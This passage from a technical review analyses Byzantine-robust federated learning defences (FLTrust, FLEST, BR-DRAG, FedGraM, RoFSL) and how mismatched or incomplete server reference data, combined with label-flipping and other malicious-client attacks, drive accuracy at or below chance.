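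Reference data that are merely unrelated to the clients' data need not produce such a reversal. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. With $d$ parameters, their cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, or 0.007 for the 21,802-parameter network that Xiang and colleagues trained on MNIST. FLTrust divides by the sum of the scores, which removes the effect of their small size, so only the sign of the cosine matters. If that sign changed at random from round to round, control of the model would alternate between honest clients and sign-flipping attackers, and the model would wander around its starting point. A lasting reversal requires the reference update to keep pointing away from the honest updates.

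### Stalled, stuck on one answer or consistently wrong

A model that ends near chance level may have stalled, staying roughly as it was because the server rejected every update or because the steps cancelled out. An untrained model that stalls stays at chance level, but a pretrained one keeps its old accuracy. Perifanis and Pavlidis started from an accurate model, so a complete stall in their set-up would have looked like a success.

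The model may also have collapsed onto one class, as FLTrust probably did when its reference dataset held only ones.

A consistently wrong model, by contrast, has learned something about the data. Suppose two hospitals record the same test result, but one codes "positive" as 1 and the other as 0. The server's reference data comes from one hospital and the clients' data from the other, so every reference label is reversed relative to the clients' labels.

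In the simplest version, each example has one feature $x$, which is +1 for positive results and −1 for negative ones. The model has one parameter $w$ and gives "positive" the probability $\sigma(wx)=1/(1+e^{-wx})$. It classifies every example correctly if $w$ is above zero and wrongly if $w$ is below zero. Training starts at $w=0$, where the model gives both labels a probability of 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, an honest client's first update is +0.5, while the reference update and the update from an attacker who flips labels are both −0.5.

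| Clients | Server's rule | First update | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 honest, 1 malicious | FedAvg | +0.4 | 100% |
| 9 honest, 1 malicious | FLTrust | −0.5 | 0% |
| 10 honest | FLTrust, no update if all scores are zero | 0 | 50% |
| 10 honest | FLTrust with the reference update as a fallback | −0.5 | 0% |

The last row shows that accuracy can fall below chance without any attacker if the reference labels are reversed and the server trains on them when no client agrees.

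The server would not detect the problem, because on its own data the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47 in the first round and the accuracy rises to 100%. To detect it, the server would have to test the model on correctly labelled data from the clients' side, which it doesn't have. With such data, it could easily correct a classifier that is always wrong by swapping its two answers.

With more classes, the usual label flip changes $l$ to $K-1-l$. If $K$ is even, as with the ten digits, every label changes, so a model that learns the flipped labels perfectly scores 0%. If $K$ is odd, the middle class keeps its label. With five classes numbered 0 to 4, the model would still get class 2 right.

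Learning is rarely perfect. If a model gives the flipped label on a share $a$ of the test images and spreads its other answers evenly over the remaining $K-1$ classes, one of which is correct, its accuracy is

$$\frac{1-a}{K-1}$$

With ten classes and $a=0.91$, this is 1%. If $a=0.1$, the model is merely guessing, and the formula gives 10%.

### How to tell below-chance accuracy from noise

With ten classes, an accuracy of 9% is below the chance level of 10%, but the difference may not be meaningful. That depends on the size of the test set, the share of each class and how much accuracy varies between runs.

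If a model guesses uniformly among $K$ classes on $n$ test images, its accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{\tfrac1K(1-\tfrac1K)/n}$. For ten classes and 10,000 images, this is 0.3 percentage points. For eight classes and 400 images, it is 1.65 points, so a score of 9.5% would be less than two standard errors below the chance level of 12.5%.

The class shares require a stricter comparison. A model whose answers don't depend on the image scores, on average, at least the share of the rarest class, $s_{\min}$. A cautious threshold for below-chance accuracy is therefore

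$$s_{\min}-3\sqrt{\frac{s_{\min}(1-s_{\min})}{n}}$$

In MNIST's test set, the rarest digit is five, with 8.92%, which puts the threshold at 8.1%.

Some results in Cao and colleagues' test of FLTrust's components pass this check. On MNIST-0.5, three combinations of an FLTrust variant and an attack have an error of 0.94, or about 6% accuracy. A model that always gives the same answer can have an error of at most 0.911 on these images.

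All three cases arose under attack and with matched reference data, so they show that below-chance models occur but not that mismatch causes them. Krum, which uses no reference data, did even worse in the same paper. The attack designed for Krum raised its error on CH-MNIST to 0.95, compared with 0.875 for random guessing among the eight classes. On MNIST-0.5, however, its error was 0.91, the same as that of a model that always answers "five".

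A score below the threshold shows that the model's answers depend on the image in a way that lowers accuracy, but that dependence could be accidental. For example, a model that labels thick digits "one" and thin digits "eight" could score close to 0% without having learned anyone's flipped labels. Counting how often the model gives the flipped label, or listing its answers separately for each true class, would show whether it had learned them. Neither Cao and colleagues nor Xiang and colleagues report such counts.

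A single run on a large test set can show that one model is consistently wrong, but it takes several runs to show that a set-up regularly produces such models.

### Judging digits with Japanese characters

Xiang and colleagues combine protection against malicious clients with differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about a single training example from what a client sends. Clients add random noise to what they send, and a smaller privacy parameter $\epsilon$ means more noise and stronger privacy protection.

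1. Each client computes a gradient for each of 16 examples, smooths it over time and scales it to length 1. It adds the 16 gradients together, adds Gaussian noise, and sends the sum divided by 16.
2. Most of an honest message is noise, so the server knows roughly what length it should have and how its values should be distributed. It replaces any message that fails either check with zeros.
3. The server computes its own gradient on the reference dataset, which holds only two examples per class. A client's score is the inner product of its message with this gradient.
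4. The server assumes that at least a share $\gamma$ of the clients are honest. It averages the scores of the top $\gamma$ share, sets every score below that average to zero, and adds the results to each client's running total.
5. It updates the model with the messages of the $\gamma$ share of clients that have the highest totals, all with equal weight.

With matched reference data, the method kept accuracy at $\epsilon=2$ within about one percentage point of the same private training without attackers or a defence, even when 60% of the clients flipped labels.

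Xiang and colleagues then took the reference data from KMNIST, which has ten classes of cursive Japanese characters, and left everything else unchanged. The clients still held MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, USPS (handwritten digits from American mail) or Colorectal (eight classes of tissue images from cancer patients). The table gives the accuracy under label flipping, with the spread over three runs. The threshold follows from the formula above.

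| Clients' data | Threshold for below chance | Matched data, 60% malicious | KMNIST, 20% malicious | KMNIST, 40% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.1% | 96% | 7% ± 4 | 1% ± 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.1% | 80% | 6% ± 3 | 2% ± 0 |
| USPS | 5.6% | 86% | 8% ± 3 | 4% ± 1 |
| Colorectal | at most 7.5% | 74% | 9% ± 4 | 7% ± 5 |

With 40% malicious clients, accuracy is clearly below chance on the first three datasets. On MNIST, the models classified about 100 of the 10,000 test images correctly, while random guessing would get about 1,000 right. If the other errors were spread evenly, the earlier formula implies that the models gave the flipped label on about 91% of the MNIST images, 82% of the Fashion-MNIST images and 64% of the USPS images. These are rough estimates, but the first two are close to the 96% and 80% accuracy reached with matched data. The models seem to have learned the flipped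 labels about as well as they would have learned the correct ones with matched data.

The Colorectal result is inconclusive. There are only 400 test images, and the runs differ by almost as much as the average itself.

The evidence is weaker with 20% malicious clients. On MNIST, the average accuracy of 7% is only 1.3 standard errors below 10%, based on the variation between runs. But at least one of the three runs must have scored 7% or less, which is below the threshold for a test set of this size. At least one MNIST model was therefore consistently wrong, and the same reasoning applies to Fashion-MNIST. Three runs are too few to tell how often this would happen.

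Two other attacks left accuracy near chance. In the Gaussian attack, malicious clients send pure noise. When 40% of clients were malicious, accuracy was 9% on MNIST and 10% on Fashion-MNIST and USPS. When 20% were malicious, it was 12% on MNIST, 13% on Fashion-MNIST and 20% on USPS. In the optimised attack, malicious clients send messages whose total is larger than the honest clients' total and points in the opposite direction. Accuracy was 9% on MNIST, 10% on Fashion-MNIST and 17% on USPS, whether 20% or 40% of clients were malicious. None of these scores counts as below chance, since a model that always answers "five" would also score 9% on MNIST. The 17% on USPS doesn't indicate learning either, because 17.9% of the USPS test images are zeros.

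Label flipping probably did more damage because it gives the model a specific wrong answer for every image. An attack that only pushes the model away from the right answers can succeed by making it give the same answer for every image, which is still right about a tenth of the time.

### Why did the server choose the attackers?

Xiang and colleagues attribute the below-chance scores to label flipping, which aims to make the model wrong on every label. This explains what the models learned, but not why the server let the attackers train them. If 40% of clients are malicious, a server that chose clients at random would still choose mostly honest ones.

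In the Gaussian attack, malicious clients send noise, which has an inner product of zero with the server's gradient on average. If honest clients had also scored around zero, the server would have chosen many of them and the model would have learned something, because noise largely averages out. Accuracy stayed at chance, so honest clients probably scored below zero most of the time.

This could happen if the model applies what it learns about digits to the Japanese characters. It then gives confident answers that are mostly wrong, because a character's class number has nothing to do with any digit. The quickest way to reduce the loss on the characters is to weaken what the model has learned, but honest updates strengthen it. Label flippers' updates weaken it, so they get high scores.

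By itself, this would only bring the model back to chance level, because a model that had learned the flipped labels would be just as confidently wrong about the characters. New scores would then start to favour honest clients. But the server ranks clients by their totals over all rounds, so attackers with an early lead could stay selected for a long time. This is a guess, because Xiang and colleagues report neither the scores nor which clients the server chose.

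The result also depends on the assumed honest share $\gamma$, which the paper doesn't state for this test. MNIST had 20 honest clients, so with 20% malicious clients there were 25 in all, 5 of them malicious. If the server had used the true honest share of 80%, it would have chosen 20 clients each round, at least 15 of them honest, and it is hard to see how 5 label flippers could then have pushed accuracy down to 7%. If it had assumed that only 20% were honest, it would have chosen 5 clients, all of whom could have been malicious.

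Xiang and colleagues recommend assuming that only a small share of clients is honest, and their tests with matched data support this. When half of the clients were honest, assuming 20% lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points at $\epsilon=2$. But when the reference data reverse the ranking, this assumption is harmful, as it was for Zeno in the example with nine honest clients and one attacker.

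### How far the result generalises

Xiang and colleagues conclude that the reference data must be the same kind as the clients' data. They add that KMNIST may look too different and that a more similar dataset might work. The second statement is safer, because they tried only one alternative source.

The test also changed two things at once. The images came from another domain, and their labels were arbitrary relative to the clients' labels, since no particular character corresponds to the digit zero. Testing a server that held digits with shuffled labels, or printed digits with correct labels, would show which change lowered accuracy. There was no run without attackers, so the results don't show how much harm the mismatch does when all clients are honest.

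Changes to the reference data have done much less harm when they left the labels correct. In *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, grey reference images only delayed training, and accuracy still passed 80%. A model trained on 1,500 matched images alone reached at most 60.9%, so the server gained a great deal from the clients even with grey images.

Missing classes caused a complete failure in the same experiments. When the reference images covered only two of the ten classes, accuracy never rose above 16% in 100 rounds. If all ten classes were equally common, a model that recognised only those two, but did so perfectly, would score 20%, so the result fits a model that has learned part of what the server could check. The 16% peak is above chance, but the final model may have been worse.

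Generated images can also be good enough if their labels are right. *Federated Learning Client Pruning for Noisy Labels* (2024) tests a method that uses a validation dataset to remove clients with many wrong labels. Replacing the real validation images with images from the text-to-image program Stable Diffusion changed accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These clients had mislabelled data but were not attacking, so the task was easier than the one Xiang and colleagues set. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* does test against attacks, and still reports useful results with letters drawn from a computer font and photographs from another collection. Both are much closer to the clients' data than Japanese characters are to clothes or tissue.

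## FLEST, BR-DRAG and FedGraM: designs meant to tolerate skewed or incomplete reference data

In the earlier example of reversed training, the server followed a single attacker because it gave more weight to its reference update than to the agreement of nine clients. Three later schemes are designed to depend less on the reference data. FLEST gives weight to agreement among the clients when the reference data seem unreliable. BR-DRAG shifts client updates towards the reference update instead of discarding them. FedGraM checks whether each client's model can tell a few examples apart, without using a reference update.

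### FLEST: a second score from the clients

FLEST (2023) keeps FLTrust's rescaling of every update to the length of the reference update but changes the weights.

1. The server computes FLTrust's trust score $TS_i$ for each client.
2. It sorts the client updates into ten clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points. It treats the largest cluster as honest and calculates that cluster's mean, $\bar g$.
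3. Each client gets a confidence score, which is the cosine of its update with $\bar g$, with negative values set to zero:

$$CS_i=\max\left(\frac{\langle g_i,\bar g\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|\bar g\|},\,0\right)$$

4. The client's weight is a mixture of the two scores:

$$STS_i=\gamma\,TS_i+(1-\gamma)\,CS_i$$

The ratio $\gamma$ changes every round. The server sorts the trust scores and averages the middle half, which gives a typical value $T$ that a few extreme clients can't distort. It does the same with the confidence scores to get $C$. The trust scores count for more when $T$ is high compared with $C$. The examples below use $\gamma=T/(T+C)$, a simple formula that behaves this way.

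FLEST assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. If most trust scores are low, some honest clients must have low scores, so the reference data are probably at fault. In the example of reversed training, where nine honest clients send (1, 0), only the attacker has a positive trust score. The middle half of the trust scores are therefore all zero, so $\gamma$ is zero and the confidence scores determine the global update. The honest clients form the largest cluster, so the update is (1, 0), which is correct.

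### FLEST's results with skewed data

The FLEST experiments skewed the reference data in the same way as the FLTrust tests, using 100 examples with a growing share from one class. On MNIST-0.5, $\gamma$ averaged between 60% and 80% when the bias was small and between 20% and 50% when it was very large. The ratio falls as the bias grows, as it should, but even a very skewed reference dataset keeps a fifth to a half of the influence.

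Under the attack on the trimmed mean, FLEST's accuracy on MNIST-0.5 was 94% at a bias probability of 0.8, one point lower than with balanced data. At a bias of 1.0 and without an attack, FLEST matched plain averaging on both versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, whereas FLTrust failed. Since FLEST also rescales updates to the length of the reference update, this suggests that FLTrust fails mostly because of its weights, not the rescaling.

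FLEST's headline result is that it was "41% more accurate" than FLTrust under the adaptive attack on MNIST-0.5, at a bias of 0.8. This could mean 41 percentage points or a relative gain of 41%. Cao and colleagues measured an accuracy of 10% for FLTrust in this setting. From there, a gain of 41 points would put FLEST at 51%, while a relative gain would put it at 14%, which would hardly be worth reporting. Percentage points are therefore the likelier meaning, and in that case FLEST still got about half of the test images wrong. But the FLEST experiments used a different batch size, so FLTrust may have done better in them, and a relative gain remains possible. If FLTrust reached 67%, for example, a relative gain of 41% would put FLEST at 94%.

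The tests covered label flipping, the attack on the trimmed mean and the adaptive attack on FLTrust, but not the attack on Krum, which had defeated FLTrust on MNIST-0.1 at a bias of only 0.6. This attack could be a particular problem for FLEST because the malicious clients send nearly identical updates, which would fall into one cluster. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the other 80 have varied data, the honest updates might split evenly into nine clusters of about nine members each. The attackers' cluster would then be the largest, so FLEST can fail even with a large honest majority.

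FLEST's convergence theorem assumes that the reference data and the clients' data have the same distribution, so it doesn't cover the skewed data that FLEST is meant to handle. The proof follows the one for FLTrust and probably has the same gap.

### BR-DRAG: bending updates towards the reference

BR-DRAG, the scheme in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, gives every client the same weight but changes what the client sent. If $\theta_i$ is the angle between the client update $g_i$ and the reference update $g_0$, the server computes

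$$\lambda_i=c\,(1-\cos\theta_i),\qquad v_i=(1-\lambda_i)\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i+\lambda_i\,g_0$$

and moves the model by the plain average of the $v_i$. The more an update diverges from the reference update, the more of it the server replaces.

The constant $c$ lies between 0 and 1. One version of the paper's theorem gives a formula for $c$ based on the share of malicious clients and the directions of their updates, which are unknown in a real deployment. The experiments use $c=0.5$, the value this formula gives if every malicious update points in exactly the opposite direction to the reference update. The next table shows the effect on a single client, with lengths given as multiples of the reference update's length.

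| Cosine with $g_0$ | FLTrust's trust score | Share replaced, $\lambda$ | Part of $v$ along $g_0$ | Part of $v$ at a right angle to $g_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

FLTrust gives no weight to an honest client's update that is at a right angle to the reference update, but BR-DRAG keeps half of it. The BR-DRAG paper presents this as the main advantage when clients' data differ. An attacker that reverses an honest update does little damage under BR-DRAG, because the server replaces most of what the attacker sends.

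The drawback is that BR-DRAG follows the reference update even more closely than FLTrust does. With $c=0.5$, the part of $v_i$ along $g_0$ is $(1+\cos^2\theta_i)/2$ times as long as $g_0$, so it is always at least half as long. The global update always lies within 49 degrees of the reference update, compared with 90 degrees for FLTrust.

In the toy model whose server has no threes, the update from the client with the threes points in exactly the opposite direction to the reference update, so BR-DRAG replaces it completely. The global update is then 0.75 times the reference update, although the three honest updates average to zero. With FLTrust, the global update is 0.5 times the reference update, so BR-DRAG moves the model 50% further in the wrong direction here.

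The paper proves convergence for any share of malicious clients, but the proof treats the server's gradient as a gradient of the clients' own average loss, so the remaining error in the bound has no term for mismatch. The proof also assumes that the honest updates, on a weighted average, agree with the reference update. This assumption can fail when the reference data are badly mismatched.

### BR-DRAG with fewer, corrupted or missing examples

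The experiments had 40 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The default reference dataset held 3,000 images from trusted clients, more than twice the average of 1,250 per client if all 50,000 training images were divided among the clients. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation* varied this dataset in three ways. It gives the accuracies only in plots, but its text describes the results as follows.

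- Size: with reference datasets of 2,000 to 6,000 images, accuracy was lower when the dataset was smaller.
- Corruption: between 0% and 10% of the 3,000 images were corrupted. More corruption lowered accuracy, but BR-DRAG with 5% corrupted data was about as accurate as FLTrust with clean data.
- Missing classes: deleting all images of three classes lowered accuracy, but BR-DRAG still did better than FLTrust with the complete dataset.

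The last test was mild if it used CIFAR-100, as the text states, but more severe if it used CIFAR-10, as the caption of the plots states. A model that failed on the three missing classes and was otherwise unaffected would lose at most 3 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-100, but up to 30 on CIFAR-10.

Comparing BR-DRAG on damaged data with FLTrust on good data also doesn't show which scheme tolerates damage better. BR-DRAG had reported leads of 13.4% and 9.8% in two CIFAR-10 tests with sign flipping and undamaged reference data, so it could lose more accuracy than FLTrust and still be more accurate. A test of tolerance would measure how much accuracy each scheme loses when both use the same damaged dataset.

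The attack in these tests was probably weak too. In what the paper calls noise injection, a malicious client multiplies its honest update by a random number with mean zero. Half the time the number is positive, and the update becomes identical to an honest one once either scheme rescales it. Only the other half of the malicious updates point the wrong way.

Corruption is also a different problem from mismatch. If a tenth of the reference examples have random labels, their errors largely cancel out. In the toy model, such labels leave the class shares unchanged on average, so the reference gradient is also unchanged on average. A missing class, however, shifts the gradient in the same direction every round. Tolerance of 5% corruption is therefore weak evidence that a design will tolerate mismatch.

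Another experiment was meant to isolate the benefit of bending the updates. It replaced BR-DRAG's formula with FLTrust's trust scores and left the rest unchanged, and accuracy fell. But the modified version still divided by the number of clients, while FLTrust divides by the sum of the trust scores. If 30% of clients have a score of zero and the others a score of 0.4, this makes the steps only 0.28 times as long as FLTrust's. The lower accuracy may simply reflect slower training.

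### FedGraM: can the model tell the classes apart?

*FedGraM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses just one reference example per class. The layers of a neural network before the final decision turn an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A good model gives images of different classes clearly different embeddings, and FedGraM scores each client's model on how well it does this.

1. The server runs the $K$ reference examples through the client's model and rescales each embedding to length 1. The embeddings form the rows of a matrix $P$.
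2. It computes the Gram matrix $G=PP^{\top}$, whose entries are the cosines between pairs of embeddings.
3. The score is the norm of this matrix:

$$\|G\|=\sqrt{K+\sum_{j\neq k}\cos^2\theta_{jk}}$$

4. The server drops the 30% of models with the highest scores and averages the rest.

With ten classes, the score is 3.16 if all embeddings are at right angles to each other and 10 if they are all the same. It is 3.69 if every pair has a cosine of 0.2, and 5.70 if every cosine is 0.5.

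Accuracy on 10 images can take only 11 values, while the Gram matrix compares 45 pairs of classes on a continuous scale. In a demonstration early in training, Wu and colleagues found that the Gram matrix score from 10 images separated malicious from honest models better than accuracy on 100 images did.

FedGraM avoids two kinds of mismatch by design. Class shares can't be skewed if the server has exactly one example of each class. Conflicting labels do no direct harm because the score depends only on how differently the model represents the examples, so swapping the names of two classes doesn't change it.

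This also means that FedGraM may overlook label flipping, because a model trained with zeros and nines consistently swapped can still learn to tell them apart. The results fit this, although label flipping did little damage even to plain averaging. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the clients' data differed most (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.2). There were 500 clients, 10% of them malicious, and the server sampled 50 per round.

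| Attack | Plain averaging | FLTrust | FedGraM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 68.1% | 30.4% | 68.0% |
| Attack on trimmed mean | 27.6% | 26.8% | 69.6% |
| Min-Max | 39.6% | 17.6% | 69.5% |
| Min-Sum | 17.2% | 27.4% | 64.9% |

FedGraM's advantage over plain averaging is large against every attack except label flipping. FLTrust's poor results depend partly on the set-up. When all 50 clients took part in every round, FLTrust reached 70.3% under Min-Max, slightly above FedGraM's 69.5%. It still failed under Min-Sum, a variant of Min-Max that limits the malicious update's total distance from the honest ones, reaching 14.8% compared with FedGraM's 75.4%.

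### FedGraM when classes are missing

Wu and colleagues point out that a server may not be able to get an example of every class. They tested FedGraM with reference datasets that covered 50% and 30% of the classes in CIFAR-10 and in SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and 50% and 10% of the classes in CIFAR-100. FedGraM still withstood some attacks, but it failed against Min-Sum on all three datasets.

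One reason may be that the number of pairs shrinks quickly as classes are removed. Ten classes form 45 pairs, five form 10, and three form only 3. But this can't be the whole explanation, because ten of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 form as many pairs as the complete CIFAR-10 set, which was enough to limit the damage from Min-Sum. Wu and colleagues suggest that with missing classes the score captures only part of a model's behaviour. A malicious model could then separate the classes the server can check and confuse the others.

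The failure may be worse than these tests suggest, because Wu and colleagues recorded each model's highest accuracy during training, not its final accuracy. In the two-class test in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, accuracy fell from a peak of 16% to 10.2%, about chance level, by the end of training.

That paper also varied the size of a reference dataset that covered all ten classes. The best accuracy stayed between 83.8% and 84.4% as the dataset grew from 100 to 2,000 images. The paper concludes that covering every class is the key requirement, while size mainly affects how stable training is in later rounds. A server operator with a limited budget should therefore look for examples of missing classes before collecting more of the classes it already has.

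None of the tests of FLEST, BR-DRAG or FedGraM used reference data from a different source than the clients' data. The FLEST tests took reference data from the clients' own collections and skewed its class shares, BR-DRAG's server got its images from trusted clients, and Wu and colleagues sampled FedGraM's reference data from the clients' pooled data. The test images also came from the same collections. The results don't show whether any of the three schemes would work if the clients trained on digits and the server's reference data were Japanese characters. FedGraM might do better than the others in that case, since it ignores labels, but training a model on digits may not teach it to separate Japanese characters well.

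### FedGraM's limits without mismatch

FedGraM scores each model separately, so it doesn't rely on agreement among most clients. But it always drops 30% of the models. If more than 30% of a round's clients are malicious, some of their models remain even if the ranking is perfect.

Wu and colleagues tested FedGraM with at most 15% malicious clients. In some of their results, accuracy fell as the share of malicious clients rose, although they say that the share does not affect FedGraM. On CIFAR-10 under the Min-Sum attack, accuracy fell from 73.3% with 5% malicious clients to 63.3% with 15%. On SVHN under the attack on the trimmed mean, it fell from 93.6% with 10% to 84.6% with 15%, below the trimmed mean's 86.6%. With 15% malicious clients, a round of 50 clients almost never includes more than 15 malicious ones, so dropping 15 models would nearly always have been enough to remove all the malicious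 ones. The score must have ranked some malicious models above honest ones.

Wu and colleagues also designed an attack against their own defence. The malicious clients train their models to spread all embeddings as far apart as possible, even those of images from the same class. Such a model gets a good score but is useless as a classifier. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 22.0% when the clients had similar data and to 40.5% when their data differed strongly. Combining the remaining models with a trimmed mean instead of a plain average raised accuracy to 72.3% and 65.8% respectively. This works well with 10% malicious clients, but the trimmed mean needs an honest majority among the models that pass the filter.

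### Does the honest majority come back?

Unlike FLTrust, FLEST needs most clients to be honest. BR-DRAG does not, but it depends more on the reference data. The next table compares them in two situations where honest clients send (1, 0) and malicious clients send (−1, 0).

| Clients | Reference update | FLTrust | FLEST | BR-DRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 honest, 1 malicious | (−0.6, 0.8), badly mismatched | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−0.34, 0.59) |
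| 5 honest, 7 malicious | (1, 0), correct | (1, 0) | (−0.47, 0) | (1, 0) |

In the first row, only FLEST moves the model in the right direction. BR-DRAG does less damage than FLTrust, but the attacker isn't the main cause of its error. Without the attacker, its global update would be (−0.28, 0.64), which still moves the first parameter the wrong way.

In the second row, only FLEST fails. The seven malicious clients form the largest cluster and get confidence scores of 1. Most trust scores are zero, so $\gamma$ falls to a third, even though the reference update is perfect. FLEST would need $\gamma$ above 0.58 to move the model in the right direction. The experiments with BR-DRAG fit this pattern. It kept converging with 60% malicious clients, while two methods based on the geometric median degraded severely.

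No formula for $\gamma$ can remove this conflict. Suppose five clients agree with the reference update and seven send its exact opposite. Either the reference data are good and the seven are malicious, or the reference data are misleading and the seven are honest. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, but the correct update is (1, 0) in the first and (−1, 0) in the second. A server that lets clients overrule its reference data must therefore assume something about the clients, such as a limit on how many are malicious.

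The same ambiguity affects a proposal, made alongside FLEST, to collect new reference data whenever $\gamma$ falls below a threshold. A low $\gamma$ would be a useful warning if the server could be sure that most clients were honest. But $\gamma$ would also be low with a malicious majority, and replacing one good reference dataset with another would not raise it.

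## RoFSL: font-drawn letters and images from another collection as reference data

*Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, by Mai, Chakrabarti, La and Maity, tests a defence called RoFSL. Its tests only use reference data from a different source than the clients' data, unlike those of FLEST, BR-DRAG and FedGraM. The server uses the reference data twice in each round, first to filter the client updates and then to train the model.

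### Reference data with deliberate faults

EMNIST is a collection of handwritten letters and digits, grouped into 45 classes for the experiments. The server had 900 artificial images, 20 per class, showing each character in one cursive computer font at five angles and four sizes. Many EMNIST classes mix capital and small letters, but the server's images showed only one of the two.

For CIFAR-10, the server had 900 photographs from another collection, STL-10, with 100 for each of nine classes. STL-10 has no photographs of the tenth class, frogs.

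Models trained on the server's data alone reached at most about 22% accuracy on either dataset, even after a search for good training settings. That is ten times chance on EMNIST and about twice chance on CIFAR-10. The reference data therefore contain some useful information, but far too little to replace the clients' data. Still, the server had more data than any one client. The 450 EMNIST clients held about 240 images each, and the 1,000 CIFAR-10 clients held 50 each.

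### One round of RoFSL

The server picks 20 clients at random. Each honest client trains on its own data and returns an update $g_i$. The server then takes four steps.

1. Filter: the server computes the gradient of its own loss, $\nabla f_s(w)$, and applies one of two filters. The angle filter keeps an update if it lies within 90 degrees of $-\nabla f_s(w)$, the direction in which the server's loss falls fastest. The loss filter computes a variant of the Zeno++ score,

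$$s_i=-\langle g_i,\nabla f_s(w)\rangle-\rho\|g_i\|^2,$$

   with $\rho=0.1$, and drops the half of the updates with the lowest scores.

2. Combine: the server computes an approximate geometric median of what remains.
3. Clip: if the combined update is longer than 1, the server shortens it to length 1.
4. Train: starting from the resulting model, the server takes ten gradient steps on the reference data and clips this change too. A weight $\gamma$ multiplies the server's loss, so $\gamma=0$ switches the training off.

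The geometric median works only if most of the updates that pass the filter are honest. If 60% of all clients are malicious, they outnumber the honest clients among those sampled in about three rounds out of four. A perfect loss filter would usually restore the honest majority. In a typical round with 12 malicious and 8 honest clients, it would keep all 8 honest updates and 2 malicious ones. But in roughly one round in 20, fewer than five of the sampled clients are honest, and even a perfect filter would leave a malicious majority. Clipping limits the damage in such rounds, and the server's own training may repair some of it.

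### Filtering and training work only together

Half of the malicious clients reversed their updates and multiplied them by a random factor between 0.1 and 10.1. The other half trained on labels shifted by one class, with learning rates between 0.1 and 2.1 times the normal rate. The table shows accuracy when the clients' data differed strongly from one another (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1). All four versions use the geometric median and clipping, and the server's training has a weight of 0.1.

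| Clients' data | Malicious clients | No filter, no training | Loss filter only | Server training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | none | 84.96% | 84.11% | 84.91% | 83.45% |
| EMNIST | 30% | 81.47% | 67.07% | 81.74% | 83.34% |
| EMNIST | 60% | 4.78% | 2.22% | 7.80% | 77.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 71.40% | 67.38% | 71.06% | 67.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30% | 61.36% | 52.03% | 61.53% | 64.72% |
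| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 11.78% | 11.81% | 12.61% | 44.60% |

With 60% malicious clients, neither the loss filter nor the server's training helps on its own. Together they reach 77.32% accuracy on EMNIST. The server's own data yield only 22%, so it must be learning a great deal from the honest clients. The gain on CIFAR-10 is smaller, and accuracy there stays 23 points below what the same defence reaches without attackers.

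The 2.22% is the chance level for 45 classes, with no reported variation, which fits a model that gives the same answer to every image.

The angle filter does much worse against a malicious majority. With the same server training, it reaches 37.67% on EMNIST and 16.09% on CIFAR-10.

### Why does the loss filter need server training?

With 30% malicious clients on EMNIST, adding the loss filter without server training lowers accuracy from 81.47% to 67.07%. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* attributes this drop to the removal of honest updates. The filter always discards half of the updates, even though the geometric median can already handle 30% malicious clients.

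This is probably only part of the explanation. The filter also discards half of the updates when there are no attackers, all of them honest, and accuracy falls by less than one point. Discarding updates at random would leave the malicious share at 30% on average, though it would vary more from round to round. A loss of 14 points suggests that the filter keeps malicious updates at a higher rate than honest ones.

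Yet adding server training with a weight of just 0.05 raises accuracy with the filter to 83.45%, higher than without it. The way RoFSL scores updates may explain this. Unlike Zeno++, it doesn't rescale them first, so both the inner product and the penalty depend on an update's length.

Suppose an honest update has length 1 and the mismatch gives it a cosine of −0.2 with the direction given by the server's data. If an attacker reverses this update and multiplies it by five, the result has a cosine of 0.2 and a length of 5.

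| Length of the server's gradient | Honest score | Malicious score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.1 | 2.5 | malicious |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | −2.0 | honest |

When the server's gradient is large, its misleading direction determines the ranking. Once the model fits the server's 900 images, the gradient is small and the length penalty determines the ranking instead. The loss filter may then work mainly by removing unusually long updates, which it could do with almost any reference data.

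This inference fits two other results. The angle filter, which ignores length, does much worse, and changing $\rho$ between 0.1 and 1 makes little difference. But the angle filter also drops a different number of updates, which could also explain its worse results. Ranking updates by length alone would test the explanation directly. If the explanation is right, attackers could get past the filter more easily by reversing their updates without lengthening them.

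The geometric median also matters. In a CIFAR-10 test with 30% malicious clients, a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3 and no server training, the loss filter reached about 56% accuracy with the geometric median but only 11–12% with a plain average. The version with averaging resembles Zeno++ and is these experiments' closest test of Zeno++ with out-of-distribution data. The test is harsh, however, because updates are not rescaled, so one malicious update with a large norm can dominate the average.

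### The trap

The angle filter can fail even when every client is honest. The next table shows EMNIST accuracy without attackers when the clients' data differed less (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3).

| Weight of server training | No filter | Angle filter | Loss filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.75% | 84.07% | 84.93% |
| 0.1 | 85.65% | 85.03% | 84.74% |
| 0.2 | 85.63% | 84.29% | 84.61% |
| 0.5 | 85.52% | 68.39% | 84.55% |
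| 1 | 85.49% | 61.11% | 84.48% |
| 2 | 85.48% | 82.92% | 84.52% |

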